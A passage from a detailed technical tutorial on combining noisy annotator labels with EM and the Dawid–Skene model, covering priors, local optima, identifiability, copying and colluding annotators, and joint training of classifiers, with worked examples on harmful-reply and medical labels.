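Dempster, Laird and Rubin proved in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (1977) that, for a broad class of problems, a round of EM never lowers the likelihood. The E-step in effect builds a simpler function of the parameters that equals the log-likelihood at the current estimates and is never above it elsewhere. The M-step finds the parameters that maximize this function, so the log-likelihood at the new estimates is at least as high as before.

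### A worked round on six replies

In the six-reply example from the start, the vote shares give a "harmful" probability of 1 for reply 1, 0.33 for reply 2, 0.67 for reply 3, 0 for reply 4 and 0.5 for replies 5 and 6. These add up to 3, so the estimated prevalence of harm is 3/6 = 0.5.

Ana labelled replies 1 to 5, which hold 1 + 0.33 + 0.67 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.5 harmful replies between them. Ana answered "harmful" on replies 1, 3 and 5, which hold 2.17 of those 2.5, so her estimated chance of catching harm is 2.17/2.5 = 0.87. The same five replies hold 2.5 harmless ones, and Ana's two "harmless" answers cover 1.67 of them, or 0.67. The other two annotators follow in the same way:

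| | Answers "harmful" when harmful | Answers "harmless" when harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Ben | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Cleo | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The E-step comes next. Ana and Cleo answered "harmful" on reply 3, and Ben answered "harmless". The product for harmful is 0.5 × 0.87 × 0.67 × 1 = 0.289, and for harmless it is 0.5 × 0.33 × 1 × 1 = 0.167. The probability that reply 3 is harmful is therefore 0.289/(0.289 + 0.167), or 63%.

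| Reply | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Vote share for "harmful" | After one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | harmful | harmful | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | harmless | harmless | harmful | 33% | 12% | 0% |
| 3 | harmful | harmless | harmful | 67% | 63% | 69% |
| 4 | harmless | harmless | – | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| 5 | harmful | harmless | – | 50% | 63% | 69% |
| 6 | – | harmless | harmful | 50% | 40% | 34% |

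Every answer Cleo gave was "harmful", so both rows of Cleo's estimated matrix are the same and Cleo's answers no longer affect the probabilities. Replies 2 and 4 now have equal probabilities, even though Cleo labelled only one of them. The tie on reply 5 is also broken, because Ben often labels harmful replies "harmless", which makes that label weak evidence when it comes from him.

The labels don't uniquely determine the 69% in the last column. If EM starts with reply 1 at 100%, replies 3 and 5 at 20%, reply 6 at 10% and the other two at 0%, it leaves those values unchanged, and they fit the labels as well as the values in the table do (the likelihood is 0.0042 in both cases). Only the two annotators other than Cleo provide any information, and two are not enough to determine a unique answer, however many replies they label.

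### The anaesthetists' ratings

Dawid and Skene's patients had seven ratings each, 315 in all, with three per patient from the first anaesthetist. Pullin and colleagues refitted the model with Bayesian methods, which average over many plausible sets of matrices instead of picking the single most likely one. The refit and the 1979 EM solution agree on 41 of the 45 patients. These are the other four:

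| Patient | First anaesthetist's three grades | The other four anaesthetists | EM, 1979 | Bayesian refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 3, 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 36 | 4, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 38 | 2, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 2 |

Patient 2 got five 3s and two 4s, and EM still assigned grade 4. The second anaesthetist gave a 4 to only three patients (2, 11 and 36), the same three that EM placed in grade 4. Once these patients count fully as grade 4, the estimated chance that this anaesthetist would give a 4 to a grade-3 patient is zero. EM multiplies this zero by the probabilities of the other doctors' grades, so no number of 3s from them can return the patient to grade 3. The next M-step counts the same three patients again and gets the same zero. Ben's 1.00 in the six-reply example gets stuck in the same way, and EM then treats any reply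 he flags as certainly harmful.

The Bayesian refit gives patient 2 a 98% probability of being in grade 3. That seems more sensible, although nobody has the patients' true grades to check it.

Patient 12 gives a reason to doubt the refit. Only the first anaesthetist chose grade 2, but did so three times, and the model treats those as three independent pieces of evidence, which they may not be. This doctor gave the same grade all three times to 32 of the 45 patients, and someone who misreads a form once may well misread it the same way again. *BayesPath* (2026) addresses a similar problem with an AI model that labels each pathology slide several times, once per view. It raises each matrix entry to the power of that answer's share of the slide's votes, so a slide's repeated labels together count as one label. For patient 12, this would leave one opinion for grade 2 against four for a higher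 grade.

### Priors and annotators with few labels

The refit avoids the zeros with a prior, which works roughly like adding imaginary ratings before counting the real ones. By default, Pullin and colleagues add eight to each row of each matrix, 60% of them correct. With four grades, that is 4.8 correct ratings and about one for each wrong grade, so the second anaesthetist's estimated chance of giving a 4 to a grade-3 patient is never zero. Passonneau and Carpenter add only a fraction of a count, which removes the zeros and changes little else.

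Priors also help with annotators who have labelled few items. Suppose someone has seen three replies that were certainly harmful and caught them all. Counting alone gives a catch rate of 100%. Adding eight imaginary ratings, 4.8 of them correct, lowers it to 7.8/11, or 71%. With the same prior, someone who caught 300 out of 300 would get 99%. The prior matters less as real labels accumulate, but in a crowd where most people label only a handful of items, it has a large effect on most of the estimates.

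The choice of prior therefore affects the estimates. The Stan manual suggests adding 2.5 × K imaginary correct ratings to each row of the confusion matrix, where K is the number of classes, and one imaginary rating for each wrong class. With two classes, this assumes an accuracy of 83%, whereas Pullin and colleagues assume 60%. They warn that even 60% would be optimistic with a hundred classes.

A hierarchical version of the model, which Pullin and colleagues credit to Paun and colleagues (2018), estimates the prior from the data. It assumes that annotators' matrices vary around a common average and pulls each annotator's estimate towards that average, more strongly when the annotator has labelled few items. Pullin and colleagues report that this generally improved predictions over the original model in simulations and examples. It would presumably help least with a small group of annotators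 who differ from the rest, because it pulls their estimates towards the common average.

Even without zeros, a single best estimate of the matrices gives probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the matrices. Pullin and colleagues therefore recommend sampling from the full range of plausible matrices, and using the faster optimisation only for very large data sets. Patient 3's grade remains uncertain, with a 60% chance of grade 2 and a 40% chance of grade 1.

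### Local optima and swapped classes

EM may not find the maximum likelihood estimates, because the likelihood can have several peaks and EM climbs whichever one its starting point leads to. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that a finite run need not reach the highest peak. The description of EM in Dawid and Skene's abstract as a "slow but sure" way to find these estimates is therefore too strong. If EM starts with every class equally likely for every item, it fails completely because all the rows of each confusion matrix come out the same, so the E-step returns equal probabilities again and the estimates never change.

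The usual advice, to run EM from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood, is mostly but not always sound. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, used EM to combine the answers of nine small language models. When each model contributed several sampled answers per question, none of 25 starts beat the default one. With a single answer per model, a degenerate solution had a higher likelihood, so following the usual advice would have led them to it. Zhang, Chen, Zhou and Jordan (2016), in *Spectral Methods Meet EM*, instead use another method to compute a good starting point for EM.

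With two classes, we can exchange the rows of every annotator's matrix and exchange the prevalences without changing the likelihood. Every harmful reply is then in the class called "harmless", and annotators who were right 90% of the time are now wrong 90% of the time. With four grades, each solution has 24 versions with the same likelihood. The labels can't rule any of them out, so we can only choose between them by assuming that most annotators are usually right.

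Starting from vote shares builds in that assumption and normally leads EM toward the correct solution. EM can then use even a malicious annotator's labels because, as Raykar and Yu note, it learns the reversed matrix and in effect flips the labels back. But this requires a majority of honest annotators to compare with, and Passonneau and Carpenter warn that too many adversaries would make it impossible to tell true labels from deliberately false ones. Honest mistakes can cause the same problem if most of the crowd misses subtle harm. The vote shares then initially favor the wrong label for those replies, and EM may well treat the few annotators who notice the harm as wrong.

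A few items with known labels make the estimates more reliable. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of video clips with sound, holds the labels of a trusted subset fixed throughout EM and starts each annotator's matrix from the errors they made on it. The in-house experts had no such record, so their matrices started from a strong prior equivalent to 50 counts of correct answers. This prior is reasonable if the experts are more accurate than the crowd, but if they are not, it will take many labels to correct it.

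None of these remedies helps when annotators share mistakes. In a thesis on evaluating medical tests, Torrance (1994) found that observers whose errors depend on one another look more accurate than they are, while independent observers in the same group look less accurate. This happens because EM treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. When two of three annotators make the same mistake, the third annotator's estimated matrix gets worse even though their label was correct. Majority voting would also choose the pair's label, but it wouldn't give the pair extra weight for agreeing.

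### Simpler matrices

Another remedy for scarce labels is to estimate fewer numbers per annotator.

| Model | Numbers per annotator, K classes | With four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Full confusion matrix | K(K − 1) | 12 |
| One accuracy per class | K | 4 |
| One-coin | 1 | 1 |

The middle version keeps a separate accuracy for each true class but spreads the errors evenly over the wrong answers. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so it is the same as the full model. With four grades, it can't capture that doctors' errors are usually off by only one grade. Pullin and colleagues compared the two models on the anaesthetists' ratings by how well each predicts the ratings for a patient left out of the fit. They write that the simpler model does slightly better, but in their figures the full model has the better score, −234.0 against −245.7 (higher is better), with a standard error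 of 3.2 for the difference. So even with only 315 ratings, modelling the near misses improved prediction despite the extra parameters, though the priors probably helped.

The one-coin model also drops the differences between classes. Its M-step sets annotator m's accuracy, pₘ, to the average probability of m's answers under the current estimates. With K classes, the log-odds weight becomes ln(pₘ(K − 1)/(1 − pₘ)). An annotator who is right 40% of the time has a negative weight with two classes, but a weight of +0.69 with four, where guessing would be right only 25% of the time.

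Rozza and colleagues chose this version for their nine language models. They also restricted accuracies to between 0.02 and 0.98 to keep every weight finite. Weights estimated this way did about as well as weights fitted to questions with known answers, which suggests that agreement can stand in for an answer key. On a task like the harmful-reply example, though, one-coin weights would repeat the error described earlier, however well EM estimates them.

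### Items of unequal difficulty

All of these models treat the items in a class as equally hard. GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues introduced in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), gives annotator m an ability αₘ and item n an easiness βₙ, which is always positive. The annotator is right with probability

P(aₙₘ = yₙ) = 1/(1 + e^(−αₘβₙ)).

When an item is very hard, βₙ is close to 0 and every annotator's chance of labelling it correctly is close to 50%. An annotator with zero ability has a 50% chance on every item, and one with negative ability is wrong more often than right. EM can fit this model too, but the M-step has no simple formula, so the software improves its estimates of the abilities and difficulties in small steps.

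In one simulation in the GLAD paper, 50 annotators label 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everyone gets the easy images right. On the hard ones, good annotators are right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but this must be the wrong way round. If 48 of the 50 annotators were right 95% of the time, their majority vote would almost never be wrong, whereas two good annotators and 48 bad ones would produce roughly the 11.2% error reported for majority voting.

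Dawid and Skene's method does worse here because it averages each annotator's accuracy over easy and hard images. The good annotators are right on 97.5% of all images, and the bad ones on 77%, thanks to the easy images. Based on these averages, a good annotator should get three times the weight of a bad one, but on the hard images, where the weights matter, the correct ratio is about 18 to 1.

The paper has less evidence from real data. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, and two certified experts supplied the reference labels. GLAD matched the experts on 78.12% of the photographs and majority voting on 71.88%, a difference of ten photographs. The paper doesn't report how Dawid and Skene's method did on these photographs. It also reports that EM gave nearly the same accuracy from 50 random starts on simulated data, but every start assumed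 that all annotators had zero or positive ability, which keeps EM well away from the swapped solution.

GLAD models item difficulty but replaces the confusion matrix with a single ability for each annotator, so it can't represent Ben, who is lenient rather than careless. It also can't represent an item that misleads most competent people, because it gives any annotator with positive ability a better than even chance of being right. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) starts from a model with separate sensitivity and specificity and adds three effects for each item: its difficulty, how sharply it separates good annotators from bad, and how easily one can guess it. Three or five labels per item give little information for estimating all of these. Models that also use the content of the item can pool information across similar items.

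### Scoring and removing spammers

A company that has estimated the matrices may also want to know whom to keep paying. With more than two classes, Raykar and Yu extend their spammer score by comparing every pair of rows in the matrix:

Sₘ = (1/(K(K − 1))) Σ (Cₘ(j, l) − Cₘ(k, l))²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes j < k and all answers l. As with two classes, a spammer scores 0 and a perfect annotator 1. Suppose someone always recognises the first of three classes but tosses a coin between the other two. Their score is 0.5, and their labels are still worth having if the company mainly cares about the first class.

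In principle there is no need to remove spammers, since equal rows already cancel out of Bayes' rule. In practice the company has only estimates. A spammer with 20 labels will agree with the consensus a little too often or too seldom by luck, EM will give those labels some weight, and with enough spammers the noise adds up. Raykar and Yu therefore use a prior that pulls every annotator *towards* being a spammer:

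P(sensitivity, specificity) ∝ exp(−λₘ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²/2).

The algorithm estimates a separate λₘ for each annotator from the data, and this value sets the strength of the pull. It stays small for a useful annotator, whose labels counteract the pull, but grows for a spammer. Once λₘ passes a threshold, the algorithm drops that annotator and re-estimates everything from those who remain. Raykar and Yu report accuracy as good as or better than that of earlier methods, with far fewer annotators.

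Wullschleger and colleagues describe another approach, MACE, which assumes that an annotator either gives the true label or produces noise. The noise can favour one answer, so with two classes MACE can represent Ben as an annotator who recognises the true label 55% of the time and otherwise answers "harmless" about nine times in ten. That 55% is sensitivity + specificity − 1, which Raykar and Yu square to get his score of 0.30. With more classes, MACE is more restrictive than a full matrix because its noise doesn't depend on the true label. For example, it can't represent a doctor whose mistakes are usually off by one grade.

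## When error rates can be recovered without known answers

EM always returns estimates, even when other values fit the labels equally well, as in the six-reply example. A model is *identifiable* if enough data would determine its parameters uniquely. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that when Dawid and Skene proposed their model, nobody understood under what conditions it is identifiable. Identifiability depends mostly on how many annotators there are and whether they err independently.

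### Accuracy from agreement

In a two-class example of the one-coin model, Dana is right 90% of the time, Eli 80% and Femi 70%, and their errors are independent. The company sees only how often each pair agrees. Dana and Eli agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Dana and Femi agree on 66% of items, and Eli and Femi on 62%.

If the answers are coded +1 and −1, the product of two answers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. Its average works out to

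average of aₙᵢaₙⱼ = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

Call 2p − 1 an annotator's *edge*. It is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The average product is also twice the agreement rate minus one, so the three rates give three equations:

- Dana's edge × Eli's edge = 0.48
- Dana's edge × Femi's edge = 0.32
- Eli's edge × Femi's edge = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of Dana's edge. Her edge is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. Eli's edge is then 0.6 and Femi's is 0.4, so their accuracies are 80% and 70%. None of these calculations requires knowing the correct answers.

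With only Dana and Eli, there would be one equation and two unknowns. Their 74% agreement fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 100% and 74%, or 84.6% each. Adding a third annotator who guesses at random doesn't help, because the two equations involving that annotator reduce to 0 = 0.

The square root can also be positive or negative. Annotators who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree exactly as often as Dana, Eli and Femi do. In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) choose the sign by assuming that most annotators do better than chance. According to the survey by Ibrahim and colleagues, knowing that one particular annotator does better than chance is enough.

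With limited data, the agreement rates are estimates. If Eli and Femi both label the same 100 items, their 62% agreement rate has a standard error of about five points. If it had been 57%, the equations would have put Dana's accuracy at 102%. When there are many annotators, Zhang and colleagues estimate each one's accuracy from the two others whose agreement differs most from chance, which avoids dividing by a small and noisy number. Their guarantee requires 64 times as many items if the third-best annotator's edge over guessing is halved, all else equal.

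### Biased annotators and unequal classes

Raw agreement is misleading when annotators favour one answer. Two people who always click "harmless" agree on everything and provide no information. Parisi and colleagues therefore use the covariance, which is the average product of two annotators' answers minus the product of their average answers. For two annotators who err independently,

covariance of i and j = (1 − b²) eᵢ eⱼ,

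where b is the prevalence of one class minus that of the other, and eᵢ is annotator i's sensitivity + specificity − 1. This is the quantity that Raykar and Yu square to get their spammer score, and in the one-coin model it equals the edge. The two people who always click "harmless" have a covariance of zero.

The factor 1 − b² is the same for every pair, so the three covariances are enough to rank the annotators but not to determine how good they are. The missing information is in the joint frequencies of all three annotators' answers. Three annotators with two possible answers each can produce eight patterns, and because the frequencies of these patterns sum to one, seven of them are free to vary. This matches the model's seven unknowns. Two annotators would give only three free frequencies for five unknowns.

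To find b, multiply the three annotators' deviations from their own average answers on each item, and call the average of this product T. Under the model, T = −2b(1 − b²)e₁e₂e₃, so

T² / (product of the three covariances) = 4b² / (1 − b²).

If this ratio is 2.25, b is 0.6 or −0.6, so the classes split 80–20. If the annotators beat chance, the sign of T shows which class is rarer. The covariances then give each annotator's edge, and we can combine this with how often the annotator answers "harmful" to calculate sensitivity and specificity separately.

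With many annotators, each off-diagonal covariance in the table is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Such a table is called *rank one*, and its leading eigenvector is proportional to the edges. Parisi and colleagues use this eigenvector to rank annotators and weight their votes. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) applies a later version of the method to classifiers used to search for new physics in particle collisions.

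### More than two classes

With K classes, the frequency with which annotators m, i and j answer l, l′ and l″ is

Σₖ πₖ Cₘ(k, l) Cᵢ(k, l′) Cⱼ(k, l″).

These three-way frequencies are *third-order moments*, and the frequencies for pairs of annotators are *second-order moments*. Pairs alone usually leave several solutions open, because one can mix the rows of one annotator's confusion matrix and undo the mixing in the other's. The third annotator's answers rule this out if the matrices are informative enough. The survey by Ibrahim and colleagues gives a widely used condition:

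r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M ≥ 2K + M − 1.

Here rₘ is the *Kruskal rank* of annotator m's matrix, the largest number r such that no set of r rows contains a row that is a weighted sum of the others. If all three matrices are *nonsingular*, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, three annotators are enough. With three classes, for example, their ranks sum to 9, and the condition requires 8. If one of the three annotators can't tell the second class from the third, only the other two help separate those classes. Two rows of that annotator's matrix are then equal, so its Kruskal rank drops to 1 and the sum falls to 7, which is too low.

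Even when the condition holds, the classes can be swapped, as with EM, so one still has to assume that annotators are usually right.

In principle, one could use the frequency of every combination of answers from all the annotators, but there are far too many combinations. Five anaesthetists choosing among four grades can produce 1,024, and Dawid and Skene had data on only 45 patients. Three anaesthetists can produce 64 combinations, and two can produce 16.

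### Pairs of annotators and an expert in each class

Items labelled by the same three annotators are also scarce. If each annotator labels a random tenth of 10,000 replies, two annotators share about 100 replies, but three share only about 10. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses only pairs of annotators, but its method needs an expert for each class, meaning an annotator who hardly ever gives that label to an item from another class.

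Suppose an expert answers "harmful" only when a reply really is harmful. Ana's answers on the replies the expert flags then show the "harmful" row of her matrix, and she flags 90% of them. A less reliable annotator flags a mixture of harmful and harmless replies, so Ana's rate on those falls between 10% and 90%. The company doesn't know who the experts are, but it can identify them by looking for the annotators whose flagged replies give Ana's most extreme rates. With more classes, Ana's answer frequencies lie within a shape whose corners are the rows of her matrix, and the algorithm finds the corners one at a time.

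An imperfect expert biases the result. Suppose Ben is the best annotator available for the class "harmful", and Ana actually catches 90% of harmful replies. If half of all replies are harmful, 92% of the replies Ben flags are harmful, and Ana appears to catch 84% of harm. If one reply in ten is harmful, only 57% of the replies he flags are harmful, and Ana's apparent rate falls to 56%. An expert on a rare class therefore has to be much more careful about false alarms.

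The 2019 paper also has a slower algorithm that doesn't need near-perfect experts, only annotators whose strengths are spread widely enough over the classes. This helps with three or more classes, but with two the condition again requires near-perfect experts, so the algorithm has no advantage for harmful-or-harmless labels or preference comparisons.

Both algorithms depend on which annotators label which items. An expert's answers reveal Ana's matrix only if the two have labelled some of the same items. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest assigning items so that every pair of annotators shares some, which ensures that everyone shares items with the expert, whoever that is.

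### Starting EM from the moments

Zhang and colleagues still use third-order moments, but they avoid the shortage of triples by splitting the annotators into three groups and averaging the answers within each. The groups then act like three annotators who have labelled nearly everything. From the third-order moments, they estimate an average confusion matrix for each group. They then estimate each person's own matrix by comparing that person's answers with another group's average, and use these rough estimates to start EM.

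The method requires the three average matrices to be nonsingular and the right answer to be the most likely one on average within each group, though individual annotators may be spammers or worse. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough annotators and items, a single round of EM from this start is very likely to label every item correctly and estimates the matrices almost as accurately as any method could. But the number of items their guarantee requires grows with the fifth power of K and the thirteenth power of a measure of how close the matrices are to singular, so it gives little idea of how much data a real project needs.

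Experiments suggest that the starting point often matters little but occasionally matters a great deal. On five sets of human labels, Zhang and colleagues found that the spectral start and the majority-vote start led to error rates within about one percentage point of each other. In the 2019 paper, Ibrahim and colleagues used trained classifiers as annotators on a data set with four classes, and let each one label a random half of the items:

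| Method | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4.8% |
| EM started from the majority vote | 66.5% |
| EM started from Zhang and colleagues' method | 37.2% |
| EM started from the pairwise method | 4.4% |

The votes were nearly all correct, but EM still ended up far from them, which suggests that it reached a degenerate solution. A company can catch this by comparing EM's labels with the majority vote and investigating if they differ on a large share of items.

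### Annotators with few labels

Identifiability is about unlimited data. With many classes, the Dawid–Skene model has roughly MK² free parameters, and the survey by Ibrahim and colleagues infers that one needs at least on the order of MK² labels. Four of the data sets that Zhang and colleagues used show how much this varies:

| Data set | Annotators | Classes | Parameters | Labels | Labels per parameter |
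|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 39 | 2 | 79 | 4,212 | 53 |
| Document quality (TREC) | 762 | 2 | 1,525 | 88,385 | 58 |
| Dog breeds | 52 | 4 | 627 | 7,354 | 12 |
| Web search results | 177 | 5 | 3,544 | 15,567 | 4 |

Even these averages are too optimistic for rare classes. Zhang and colleagues show that the squared error in row k of an annotator's matrix shrinks in proportion to the number of class-k items they labelled, and that no method can improve on this rate. If a class makes up 5% of the data, an annotator who labels 200 items will see about 10 from that class. If they identify eight of the ten correctly, the estimated rate of 80% has a standard error of 13 points, even if the company knows all ten true labels. Adding annotators would not reduce this error, because each has a separate matrix to estimate.

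The one-coin model uses all 200 labels to estimate one number, the annotator's accuracy, so the standard error falls to about 3 percentage points. For annotators with few labels, the choice is between this simplification and a prior that strongly influences the estimates.

### When one annotator copies another

Like EM, all these methods treat agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose Femi stops reading the items and copies Eli's answers. Femi is now right 80% of the time, like Eli, and always agrees with him. Dana agrees with each of them 74% of the time. The three products are 0.48, 0.48 and 1, so the equations give Dana an edge of √(0.48 × 0.48 / 1) = 0.48, or an accuracy of 74%, and give Eli and Femi an accuracy of 100%.

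Copying only some of the answers is enough to reverse the ranking. In this table, Femi copies a random half of the items in the middle row and labels the rest independently:

| Femi copies Eli | Dana, true and estimated | Eli, true and estimated | Femi, true and estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 90%, 90% | 80%, 80% | 70%, 70% |
| half the time | 90%, 78% | 80%, 93% | 75%, 86% |
| always | 90%, 74% | 80%, 100% | 80%, 100% |

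If the company weights votes by these estimates, it follows Eli and Femi whenever they agree. With full copying, 80% of its labels are correct, compared with 90% if it used only Dana's labels.

Labeling more items would not reveal the copying. If the two classes are equally common, two perfect annotators and one who is right 74% of the time would produce every pattern of answers exactly as often as Dana, Eli and Femi do, so no method can distinguish the two situations using only the labels.

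### Finding groups that share mistakes

A fourth annotator makes it possible to detect that something is wrong. Suppose Gus works independently and is right 70% of the time, an edge of 0.4. If all four annotators erred independently, these two products would be equal, because each would be the product of all four edges:

- (Dana with Eli) × (Femi with Gus) = 0.48 × 0.24 = 0.12
- (Dana with Gus) × (Eli with Femi) = 0.32 × 1 = 0.32

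They differ, so some errors are related, but the labels don't show whose. Eli and Femi may be copying, or they may be perfect while Dana and Gus make the same mistakes.

In *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015), Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues run this check on sets of four annotators. They score each pair by how badly the products disagree, cluster the high-scoring pairs into groups, and treat the members of a group as imperfect copies of one hidden source. The usual methods estimate each source's answers from its group, then combine the sources as if they were independent annotators. This requires at least three sources, because two would have the same problem as two annotators.

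In a simulation with 20 annotators and 10,000 items, this came close to the best possible accuracy as long as no more than six annotators shared a source. With larger groups, it began to assign annotators wrongly. Jaffe and colleagues also tested it on about a hundred programs that detect cancer mutations in DNA, with three data sets of over 100,000 items each. These are the averages of the error rates on the two classes:

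| Data set | Best single program | Majority vote | EM, assuming independence | Grouped sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| S2 | 1.8% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| S3 | 2.5% | 4.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

On all three datasets, grouping the programs worked better than assuming they were independent, although the best single program beat every combination on S2. When Jaffe and colleagues gave the independent method the true accuracy of every program, its error rates matched EM's to one decimal place. The loss therefore came from counting shared evidence several times, not from misjudging each program's accuracy.

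Another option is to model the dependence between each pair of annotators. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) uses an Ising model to do this for language models that act as annotators. A separate term for each pair adds 36 parameters for nine annotators but almost 290,000 for the 762 who labelled the TREC documents, so this approach suits small panels. It may not help even with small panels. According to Jaffe and colleagues, an earlier pairwise model by Donmez and colleagues did not make predictions more accurate.

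### Collusion

Colluding annotators agree on a set of answers to promote. Parisi and colleagues show that such a cartel adds a second pattern to the table of covariances, which becomes rank two. If the cartel's answers are unrelated to the truth and its pattern is the weaker one, the leading eigenvector gives its members no weight. In their simulations, this method stayed nearly perfect when 20% of annotators colluded, while majority voting did much worse, but every method failed when the cartel was large enough.

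Which pattern is stronger depends on the sum of the squared edges on each side. A cartel member's edge measures how consistently they follow the cartel's instructions. Suppose 73 honest annotators are each right 80% of the time, and 27 colluders follow their instructions perfectly. The honest side has a strength of 73 × 0.6² = 26.3 and the cartel has a strength of 27, so the eigenvector matches the cartel's pattern and gives everyone else no weight. A plain majority vote would still be right more than 99% of the time. The eigenvector method is safer than voting when the honest annotators are weak and the cartel's members follow instructions loosely, but it can be far worse against a small cartel whose members follow them closely.

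### Items with known answers

A few items with known answers can show whether the annotators are mostly right or mostly wrong, and which class is which, when agreement alone can't. They can also expose copying. When Dana disagrees with Eli and Femi, she is right 69% of the time, but she would never be right if they were perfect. Looking up the correct answers to three such disputes would therefore have a 97% chance of disproving the estimates that Eli and Femi are 100% accurate.

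Measuring accuracy takes more items. The company needs about 100 known answers to estimate Dana's 90% accuracy with a standard error of three percentage points. These should be a random sample of all items, because her accuracy on disputed items is much lower than her overall accuracy.

The known answers must also come from a source that the company has reason to trust more than the crowd. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares two panels that rated the same 1,600 summaries, one made up of three experts and the other of five crowdworkers. Each panel's combined ratings were reliable, yet one AI judge's scores correlated at 0.43–0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03–0.07 with the crowdworkers'. A judge like this would have looked useful if the known answers came from the experts, but nearly worthless if they came from the crowdworkers.

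Even perfect knowledge of everyone's accuracy can't replace independent opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The correlation between two models' errors averaged φ = 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

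9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. Nine models with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct answers. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of items. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of sentences on which people disagree, but Kohli found that differences in how much people disagreed explained only a small part of the gap. A company that wants more information from such a panel needs annotators who make different mistakes, rather than a new weighting of the existing nine.

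## Training the classifier and the annotator model together

The estimates so far have used only the table of labels. The replies themselves also contain information, because similar replies usually belong to the same class. Suppose Ben is the only person who labels a certain reply, and he calls it harmless. If the company knows only that 10% of replies are harmful, Bayes' rule gives a 4.5% probability that this one is. But suppose a classifier has learned from many similar replies, most of which other annotators called harmful, and it gives this reply a 90% chance of being harmful. Bayes' rule then compares 0.9 × 0.40 for harmful with 0.1 × 0.95 for harmless, which gives a 79% probability that the reply is harmful. The company can therefore tell, without buying a second label, that Ben probably made a mistake.

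The difficulty is that the classifier learns from the same unreliable labels, so joint training has to work out both at once.

### The classifier inside EM

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, changed one part of Dawid and Skene's algorithm. Where the E-step uses the prevalence of a class, which is the same for every item, they use the classifier's prediction for the item. Their classifier is a logistic regression, which gives item n the probability pₙ = σ(θ·xₙ) of being harmful. With two classes, the algorithm starts from the vote shares and estimates sensitivities and specificities as ordinary EM does. Two things change in each round:

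- The M-step also refits the classifier, using μₙ, the current probability that item n is harmful, as a soft label.
- The E-step recomputes μₙ = pₙuₙ / (pₙuₙ + (1 − pₙ)vₙ), where uₙ is the probability of the item's labels if it is harmful and vₙ their probability if it is harmless.

There is no simple formula for refitting the classifier, so the software improves θ in small steps. Any classifier that accepts soft labels works. For one that doesn't, Raykar and colleagues suggest copying each item, so that an item with a μₙ of 0.8 becomes eight copies labelled harmful and two labelled harmless.

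In log-odds, the classifier's score is added to the annotators' weighted votes, as if it were one more annotator. A prediction of 90% counts as much as one "harmful" from Ana, who is right nine times in ten. Overconfidence is therefore a problem. If the classifier predicts 99.9%, it takes four annotators as good as Ana to outvote it, and a network that has memorised wrong labels may well be that confident.

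Raykar and colleagues tested the method on medical images whose correct labels came from biopsies. Each score below is an area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one.

| Images | Trained on biopsy results | Joint training | Trained on majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 5 simulated radiologists | 0.915 | 0.913 | 0.882 |
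| Mammograms, 8 simulated radiologists | 0.915 | 0.906 | 0.884 |
| Breast MRI, 4 real radiologists | 0.909 | 0.879 | 0.828 |

They also compared joint training with a two-stage version that first estimates the labels without the image features, then trains the classifier on the resulting probabilities. Joint training reached 0.905 and the two-stage version 0.884. Both versions estimate each radiologist's error rates, so the difference isolates the benefit of using the images to estimate the labels.

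The mammogram experiment is an easy test because the simulated radiologists err exactly as the model assumes and the classifier is scored on the images it was trained on. The MRI result is more convincing because the radiologists were real and each lesion was scored by a classifier that had not been trained on it. But there were only 75 lesions, so some of the advantage over majority voting could be due to chance.

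### A layer for each annotator

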